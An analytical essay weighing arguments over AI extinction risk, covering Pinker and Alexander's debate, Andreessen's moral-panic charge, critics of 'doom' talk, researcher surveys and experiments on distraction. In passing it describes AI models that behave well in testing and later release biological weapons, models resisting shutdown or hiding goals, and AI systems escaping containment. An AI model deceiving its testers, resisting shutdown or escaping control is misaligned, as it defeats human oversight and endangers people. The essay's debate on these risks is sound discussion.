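Pinker dislikes the word "superintelligence" because he doesn't think intelligence is a substance that a mind can have more and more of. He calls intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each with knowledge of how to do a particular thing. On this view it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence, just as it makes little sense to ask whether a chess program is smarter than a weather model.

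Alexander thinks ordinary language is good enough here. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass humans. He concedes that progress will level off eventually but sees no compelling reason to expect that just below the human level. (Nor does that give any reason to expect it far above.)

Alexander also has evidence that abilities go together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found something similar in rats, primates and birds, and he says the pattern also holds when one species is compared with another. He argues that AI models show it too, since those that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in these skills.

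Four years earlier, in a debate hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Pinker had compared *g* to horsepower, which is a meaningful measure but doesn't explain how cars move (*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, 2022). That is true, and it is enough for Alexander's argument, because nobody has to understand an engine to know that a more powerful one can pull a heavier load. The evidence from AI is a little weaker than it looks, because later models had more data and computing power, which could have improved a hundred separate gadgets at once. But whether one ability is growing or a hundred are growing together hardly matters for predicting what the next model will be able to do.

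### Pinker's forecasts

Alexander's most damaging evidence is Pinker's own record. He says Pinker began predicting in 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI wouldn't get much smarter. That year, Pinker wrote in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that AI systems were "nowhere near achieving general intelligence". He called each one an idiot savant, confined to problems in which "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary".

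GPT-3 could be stumped by a question about putting two trophies on a table and adding another. When Pinker addressed whether each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, in 2022, he answered "Perhaps, though I doubt it", because he thought that huge amounts of training text could at best compensate for the lack of a model of the world. In 2023, according to Alexander, he noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and said, "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

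GPT-4 could add up the trophies, and by October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Mathematical research is about as stepwise and abstract as reasoning gets, so the limit Pinker described in 2019 no longer holds. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, announced right afterwards that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman was very worried about extinction and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed.

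Pinker hedged with "perhaps", his use of "exponentially" is hard to test, and he admitted in 2022 that AI had already refuted his intuitions about what such networks could do. But his expectations were too low each time, so his sense of what machines can't do is not much of a reason for calm. His theory that intelligence is a contraption of gadgets could still be right, since such a contraption can solve Navier–Stokes if it has the right gadgets.

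### Knowledge takes experiments

Pinker's claim that a mind can't think its way to all knowledge has held up better. Aaronson had asked him to imagine a computer simulation of Einstein that thinks a thousand times faster. Pinker replied that speed is of little use, because the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If it takes *n* yes-or-no choices to specify a theory, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and a search that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices, since 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Aaronson rightly objected that the simulation wouldn't search blindly, because by assumption it would have Einstein's talent for shortcuts.

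But Pinker also pointed out that thinking faster doesn't speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. If thinking takes up half the time of a research project and experiments the other half, a scientist who thinks a thousand times faster finishes only about twice as fast. If thinking takes 90 percent of the time, the scientist finishes about ten times as fast. The 2026 results in mathematics don't test this claim, because mathematics doesn't need a laboratory.

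Pinker's argument is good against the claim that a machine could transform physics and medicine overnight, but much weaker against the claim that AI is dangerous. In his open letter, Pinker says his opponents imagine a superintelligence with "perfect omniscience". Alexander says his case requires only a machine more intelligent than people, and no human conqueror has been omniscient.

### Misread instructions and careful engineers

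Many early warnings about AI described machines that follow an instruction with disastrous results. In one, someone tells a machine to make paper clips and it turns everything, including people, into paper clips. Pinker calls these stories self-refuting because they require humans who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge untested. They also require a machine that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple instruction. He says that working out what a speaker means in context is part of intelligence.

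Pinker has a point that today's chatbots are good at telling what people mean, and it would be strange for a superintelligence to misunderstand "make paper clips." But understanding a request is different from having the goal of carrying it out, as Pinker's own distinction between thinking and wanting implies. A swindler, for example, understands what his client wants but has other goals. The worry in 2026 is more about machines that understand their makers but pursue something else than about machines that take instructions too literally. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical verdict in Rand's voice, lists among Alexander's beliefs that a machine can have goals its builders never intended.

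Pinker replies that engineers will find any such fault. In the 2019 essay, he writes that deaths in industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 percent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He says that societies have become obsessed with safety, and that people who fear AI write as though engineers will suddenly hand the world to an untested machine.

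This is the best part of his case, and it describes how most technology became safe. But he says engineers did it with "feedback from accident statistics", which works when accidents are small enough to learn from and a machine behaves in testing as it will in use. AI may well cause plenty of small accidents before a large one, but it is less certain to behave in use as it did in testing. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes and ridicules an ending of *AI 2027* in which people test the AI before giving it power. It behaves well until "it looks like alignment was solved", meaning that its goals seem to match its makers' intentions. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and only later releases biological weapons. This is just a story, but tests alone wouldn't prevent what happens in it.

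The story also addresses Pinker's claim that an AI without human help would be "an impotent brain in a vat", since a machine needs chips and power plants, and people run those. Robbins reports that Pinker and Alexander still disagree about this. Pinker thinks this dependence protects us against apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to give up control willingly. The dependence does protect us for now, but it will protect us less as machines take over more of the work in factories and power plants.

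Pinker's advice to anyone who imagines a malevolent, tamper-proof computer is "Don't build one." He wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build an AGI, although OpenAI and DeepMind were already pursuing it openly. His advice is now close to what people alarmed about AI are asking for, and Harris despairs because he doesn't think the companies can follow it.

### Does talk of doom make people give up?

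In another essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that talk of doom does harm. People can only worry about so much, and exotic scenarios distract them from climate change and nuclear war. False alarms, he adds, can themselves be catastrophic. Fear of a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s, and fear of Iraqi weapons was used to justify the invasion of 2003. He says the greatest danger is fatalism, because people who think humanity is finished anyway see no reason to sacrifice anything to save it.

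His evidence for this is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought that our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the outlook is so grim that people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones. Pinker doesn't report how many of the more hopeful respondents agreed, so we can't tell whether pessimism made a difference. Even if the pessimists agreed more often, a gloomy temperament could explain both answers. The survey also didn't test how people respond to warnings about AI. And people who concentrate on their families can still vote for regulation.

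Fatalism could help explain why so few of the voters who call extinction likely put AI among their top two issues. But Tsimerman responded to his fear by founding an institute for AI safety, and the heads of rival companies endorsed a joint slowdown after Coxon's resignation. These people have far more influence than ordinary voters, so perhaps alarm leads to inaction mainly among people who think they can do nothing.

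The missile gap and Iraq are odd comparisons, because in both cases people feared an enemy and responded by arming or attacking. The AI argument they most resemble is the claim that America must hurry because China will develop the technology first. Pinker also concedes that people's emotions "are irrelevant if the risks are real". If warnings make people fatalistic, that is a reason to word them carefully, but it has no bearing on whether they are true.

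### Moods with decimal points

According to Robbins, Alexander estimates a 25 to 30 percent chance that AI kills everyone. Pinker cites two of Alexander's posts, which give one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points". Pinker made the same objection in 2018, arguing that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so a probability of 0.01 for such an event mostly reflects how confident someone feels.

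Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a similar complaint about Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent, which she says sounds scientific and lends authority to a wild claim. Her article also shows how loosely people repeat such estimates. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which from September 2026 means by 2036, but Shendruk restates it as "by 2030".

Pinker is right that numbers like 25 percent aren't measurements, but neither is "very unlikely," so his point doesn't favor calm. In 2018 he could add that most AI experts weren't seriously worried. However, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control.

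Pinker himself also uses a probability for an event that, like extinction, can't be repeated. He jokes that Alexander's odds make extinction more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican nomination, and links to a betting market. The market's probability is meaningful because the question is precise, the answer will be known by a set date, and traders lose money when they are wrong.

An estimate of extinction risk can meet some of these standards. It should name the event and the deadline and show its steps. Pinker complained in a 2023 comment, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that people who are alarmed pile "one dubious assumption after another" into a chain of abstract reasoning. Adding assumptions does lower a forecast's probability, but not always by much. If a forecast depends on five assumptions, each 70 percent likely given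 the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is about 17 percent (0.7⁵). At 30 percent each, it is 0.24 percent. Writing out the steps lets people argue about particular assumptions, some of which they can investigate, instead of about moods.

The forecaster should also say in advance what evidence would change the number. A probability of one in five means odds of 1 to 4. An observation twice as likely if AI is going to kill everyone as if it isn't would change the odds to 2 to 4, a probability of one in three. One fairly modest piece of evidence is therefore enough to move an estimate across the whole range that Pinker cites from Alexander's posts.

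Finally, forecasters need a track record. No one can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but people can bet on the steps that would lead there, such as whether new models resist shutdown in tests or whether developers can find a harmful goal that a colleague has hidden in a model. Pinker says that bets should be about verifiable predictions. By 2022, Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of systems like GPT, had proposed bets on what AI would be able to do by 2030, and Aaronson noticed that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric.

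Alexander's figure only partly meets these standards. He has a better record than Pinker of predicting what machines would be able to do, which is some reason to take his judgment seriously. But being right about that doesn't guarantee being right about whether machines will kill people.

Some people act without a confident estimate of the risk. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. Nobody has measured the 0.1, so the eight million is just as uncertain. His decision to have more people study the question is still sound, because it requires only that the danger isn't negligible and that study might help.

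### What the two agree on

According to Robbins, Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. Pinker's safeguards include making companies liable for harm, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. In the 2022 debate, Pinker had already said he was "all for safety", by which he meant dealing with unemployment, unfair sorting of people and deception, each with its own remedies.

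Pinker and Alexander agree less about a ban. Robbins adds that, in Alexander's view, either research on controlling AI succeeds or minds smarter than ours must be permanently banned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says Alexander also supports a global pause. Pinker is calm about extinction because he judges it improbable, but he doesn't treat AI as a low priority. Like Alexander, he thinks it needs safety work and regulation.

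## Are the warnings a moral panic or a distraction?

Pinker thinks the danger is improbable. Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers, agrees, and he also offers an explanation of why other people are afraid in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023 on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. If he is right, the people misjudging the risk are those who fear AI, rather than the calm people Harris criticizes.

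### Andreessen's case

Andreessen calls the fear of killer AI a category error. He describes AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own and control. He argues that animals have a will to survive because they evolved, whereas AI did not evolve, so it has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. This is a blunter form of Pinker's point about evolution, and it has the same weakness, because the danger depends on how a system acts, whatever it feels. A chess program will still take your queen even though it isn't alive and may not want anything.

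Andreessen also calls the fear unscientific. "What is the testable hypothesis?" he asks, and how would anyone know that a danger zone was close? Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) renewed the complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize. Andreessen's own forecast, that AI will not destroy the world, is no easier to test. Nobody can run a trial of extinction, but people can check some of the steps that are supposed to lead to it. The lawyer Matthew Butterick dismisses most such scenarios as science fiction, but in *Big AI to humanity* (2026) he writes that one step, AI systems hacking their way out of the environments meant to contain them, is plausible and already happening.

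His best-known argument is that AI has set off a moral panic, a wave of public fear that exaggerates a threat to society. He says every important new technology did the same, from electric lighting to cars, radio and the internet. He concedes that many technologies also did harm, and that a panic doesn't mean "there is nothing to be concerned about". But he argues that panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until people can't deal with it sensibly.

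Andreessen then compares people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it ruined lives, while bootleggers welcomed the ban because they profited from selling alcohol illegally. In AI, he says, the Baptists sincerely expect a catastrophe. The Bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation kept out competitors, as well as safety researchers who are paid to worry about AI's risks. He says the Bootleggers usually win, and gives the example of the "too big to fail" banks, which reformers wanted to break up after the 2008 financial crisis and which are now much larger.

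Andreessen writes that it isn't enough to impugn people's motives, but he also does so at length. He says that some of the people warning about AI are boasting, some do it for the money, and many belong to a cult. If motives count, he is an unreliable source too, because an investor can profit from the absence of rules just as the people he calls Bootleggers profit from rules. He ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are thrilled to back as many AI builders as they can.

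The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Andreessen, published a rebuttal, *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* (2023). Patel agreed that people overstate the risks from misinformation and inequality, and that regulation often backfires. But he objected that Andreessen gave aphorisms instead of arguments and never addressed the worry that people may fail to control models as capable as themselves. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen still argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder". In 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund backed by more than $100 million that supports candidates opposed to strict AI laws.

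### Fifty false alarms

Scares about new technology do recur. In 1941 the American pediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the movies. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham told a Senate subcommittee that comic books contributed to juvenile delinquency, and publishers soon adopted a code that removed most of the crime and horror from their comics. When the scholar Carol Tilley went through Wertham's files almost sixty years later, she found that he had altered and exaggerated his evidence.

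The psychologist Amy Orben explains the pattern in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020). A technology spreads, often among children, and parents worry. Politicians take up the worry but leave scientists to find out whether it is justified. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start almost from nothing, and before they have good answers, attention moves to a newer technology. This could happen whether or not the technology was harmful, so it explains why alarms recur but doesn't show that any particular alarm is false. It also fits the worry about chatbots in classrooms better than the worry about extinction, which, unlike the alarm over comic books, comes partly from the industry itself.

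A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace can help estimate how much a long run of false alarms should reassure us. It applies to someone who starts with no idea how often a thing happens. If it has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a historian lists 50 technology scares and finds that all of them were false. By this rule, the chance that the next one is true would be 1 in 52, or about 2 percent.

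Even that would not justify ignoring an alarm about extinction. A 1-in-52 chance of losing eight billion people amounts to about 154 million expected deaths. In *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial against "doomsday" talk, the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it.

The 1 in 52 also depends heavily on what goes on the list. Andreessen counts the fear of cars as a panic, but road crashes kill more than a million people a year. Some warnings were right. In 1925, after several refinery workers had died, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that leaded gasoline would slowly poison the public. Companies went on selling it, and the last country to use it in cars stopped in 2021. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the chemicals in refrigerators and spray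 cans would damage the ozone layer, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. If those two warnings replaced two false alarms on the list, Laplace's rule would give 3 in 52, almost 6 percent. Governments phased out the chemicals in time to avoid the worst damage. This makes the historian's list harder to compile, because a warning that people heed can look like a false alarm afterwards.

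Alternatively, the historian could count only warnings that a technology would kill everyone. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Two false alarms out of two give a chance of 1 in 4 that the next warning is true, but the rule isn't much use with only two cases. The physicists' response to those fears is more instructive, because they did the calculations and found a wide margin of safety. Nobody has a similar calculation showing that superintelligence would be safe or that it would be dangerous.

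A correct warning of extinction could never appear on the list, because nobody would survive to add it. Suppose humanity had faced 50 separate dangers, each with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving all of them is about half of one percent (0.9⁵⁰), but any historian alive to count them would still find 50 false alarms. Philosophers disagree about how much this undermines the record, since the historian is more likely to be alive if the dangers were small. Scares about radio and comics don't have this problem, because people would have survived to record the harm, but for the same reason we can learn little about extinction from them.

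### Critics who want more regulation

Another group of critics shares Andreessen's suspicion of the people who warn about extinction, but few of his other views. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published a reply by its founder, Timnit Gebru, with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had earlier compared language models to "stochastic parrots". They accused the letter of fearmongering and hype. They were concerned with the harm AI already causes or is about to cause: companies exploit workers, take data without permission, spread large amounts of synthetic media and concentrate power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Andreessen, by contrast, thinks existing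 laws cover nearly every bad use of AI and wants the technology built as fast as possible.

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna expanded the case in *The AI Con* (2025), which treats people who warn of doom and people who sell AI as alike because both tell the public that the machines are immensely powerful. They had already complained in Scientific American that too much AI research comes from corporate laboratories or from academics who depend on industry money. They argue both that talk of doom advertises the product and that it draws attention away from present harms, though either claim could be true without the other.

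Critics renewed both charges in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) describes talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms already known. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because opposition to data centers and classroom AI was growing across party lines. She doesn't claim to know what the executives believe, and she mentions that AI stocks fell during the latest warnings, which would be surprising if the warnings were meant as advertising.

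The political scientist David Karpf rejects the hype theory but not the calm that goes with it. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026) says that the people sounding the alarm are sincere, but that their sincerity is no reason for anyone else to believe them. He points out that almost everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an intellectual movement with roots in Yudkowsky's writing, so they could share the same mistakes.

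Others have also raised Andreessen's worry about Bootleggers. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argued that fear of superintelligence is making AI less transparent and putting it in fewer hands. The Alpena News column *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once regulated American airlines, didn't approve a single new trunk carrier in 40 years.

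### Do the people who warn stand to gain?

Scott Alexander's October 2026 essay *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* responds to the charge that the warnings serve corporate interests, mostly by showing how early they were made. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said that companies would have to cooperate to avoid an arms race. Alexander also lists people who put their own money at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. By contrast, Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and is the only one of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning who isn't worried.

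Alexander questionably counts Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three, as unaffiliated with any major AI company, though Hinton had only just left Google. But Hinton left so that he could speak freely, which does little to support the theory of a corporate plot. Coxon wrote in a thread, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), that executives tone down their fears for the press and express more of them in private.

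All this makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear to sell a product. It is much weaker evidence against Andreessen's better point, that sincere believers can provide cover for companies that gain from regulation. An executive can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer a law that smaller rivals can't afford to obey. There is money behind the other side too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says that industry insiders and political groups have been amplifying the attacks on people who warn about AI, though he grants that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. These motives are good reason to check what both sides say.

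Alexander's broadest evidence is the 2024 survey in which over half of AI researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has run similar ones since 2016. According to its *FAQ*, the team wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues. They described the topic only as the future of AI progress, paid people to take part, and got replies from 15 percent. The median answers were 5 percent on three versions of the extinction question and 10 percent on a fourth. Academics and industry researchers both had medians of at least 5 percent, so AI company salaries can't explain the worry.

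Researchers who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent. AI Impacts cites this to show that committed worriers did not dominate the sample, and it is good evidence. It also counts against Karpf's explanation, because those people can't have picked up the number from years in a subculture. But a figure people reach with little or no thought about the subject isn't an expert judgment. Ordinary Americans also gave 5 percent for human extinction, until they were allowed to answer in the form "1 in X".

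Some researchers dislike the survey itself. Tim van Erven, who studies machine learning at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without naming any mechanism. A team at University College London (UCL) took a more open approach, asking over 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3 percent prioritized existential risks (Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). In the UCL survey, which Tech Brew (2025) dates to the summer of 2024, 54 percent saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9 percent saw the reverse.

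The UCL response rate was only 4 percent, but the two surveys don't necessarily conflict. A person who gives extinction a 5 percent chance may well worry more about disinformation, which is already here. Researchers seem to resemble the public in that few raise extinction unprompted but many take it seriously when asked. They may also have become more worried since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

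### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

The claim that the warnings are a distraction is easier to test, at least among ordinary readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

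Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows the effect of reading the headlines about extinction. In the first column of results, the two capability ratings come from the February experiment and the other two ratings come from the May experiment.

| What people rated | Scale | February or May | June |
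|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, if they occur | 1–10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If warnings about extinction distracted people, the last three rows should show falls. The only fall is in the perceived impact of present harms in May. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses (adjusted *p* = 0.051), and the larger June experiment didn't reproduce it. The June figures are precise enough to make a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. Averaging the two experiments gives a fall of roughly 0.15 points, so a small distraction effect is still possible, but not one as large as critics describe.

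The experiments have two important limits. Seeing five headlines on one occasion is a weak imitation of years of news coverage. Rating scales, like poll questions that name AI, also let people call every danger serious, so they don't directly test whether one danger draws limited attention away from another.

The experiments also tested readers rather than legislators, funders or editors. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) says that the experiments don't show what happens inside institutions. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

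The evidence on institutions is patchier. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined each premise of the distraction argument and found the argument largely unsupported. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter.) They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other present harms but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They also think ChatGPT explains both the boom in AI investment and the growth in worry about extinction, so the worry needn't have caused the boom. They concede some tradeoffs. For example, a regulator who spends time cleaning biased training data may be doing nothing about extinction.

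Funders didn't obviously abandon the ethics scholars. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR a three-year, $1 million grant in 2021 and a two-year, $1.1 million grant in August 2023, after that spring's warnings. But at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted that November, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

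None of these cases shows what legislators, funders or editors would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. A better test would compare hearings, grants and news coverage before and after a sudden burst of warnings, such as the one in September 2026, which can be dated precisely. The only result so far is a rough one: candidates in the midterms who talked about AI still talked mostly about present harms.
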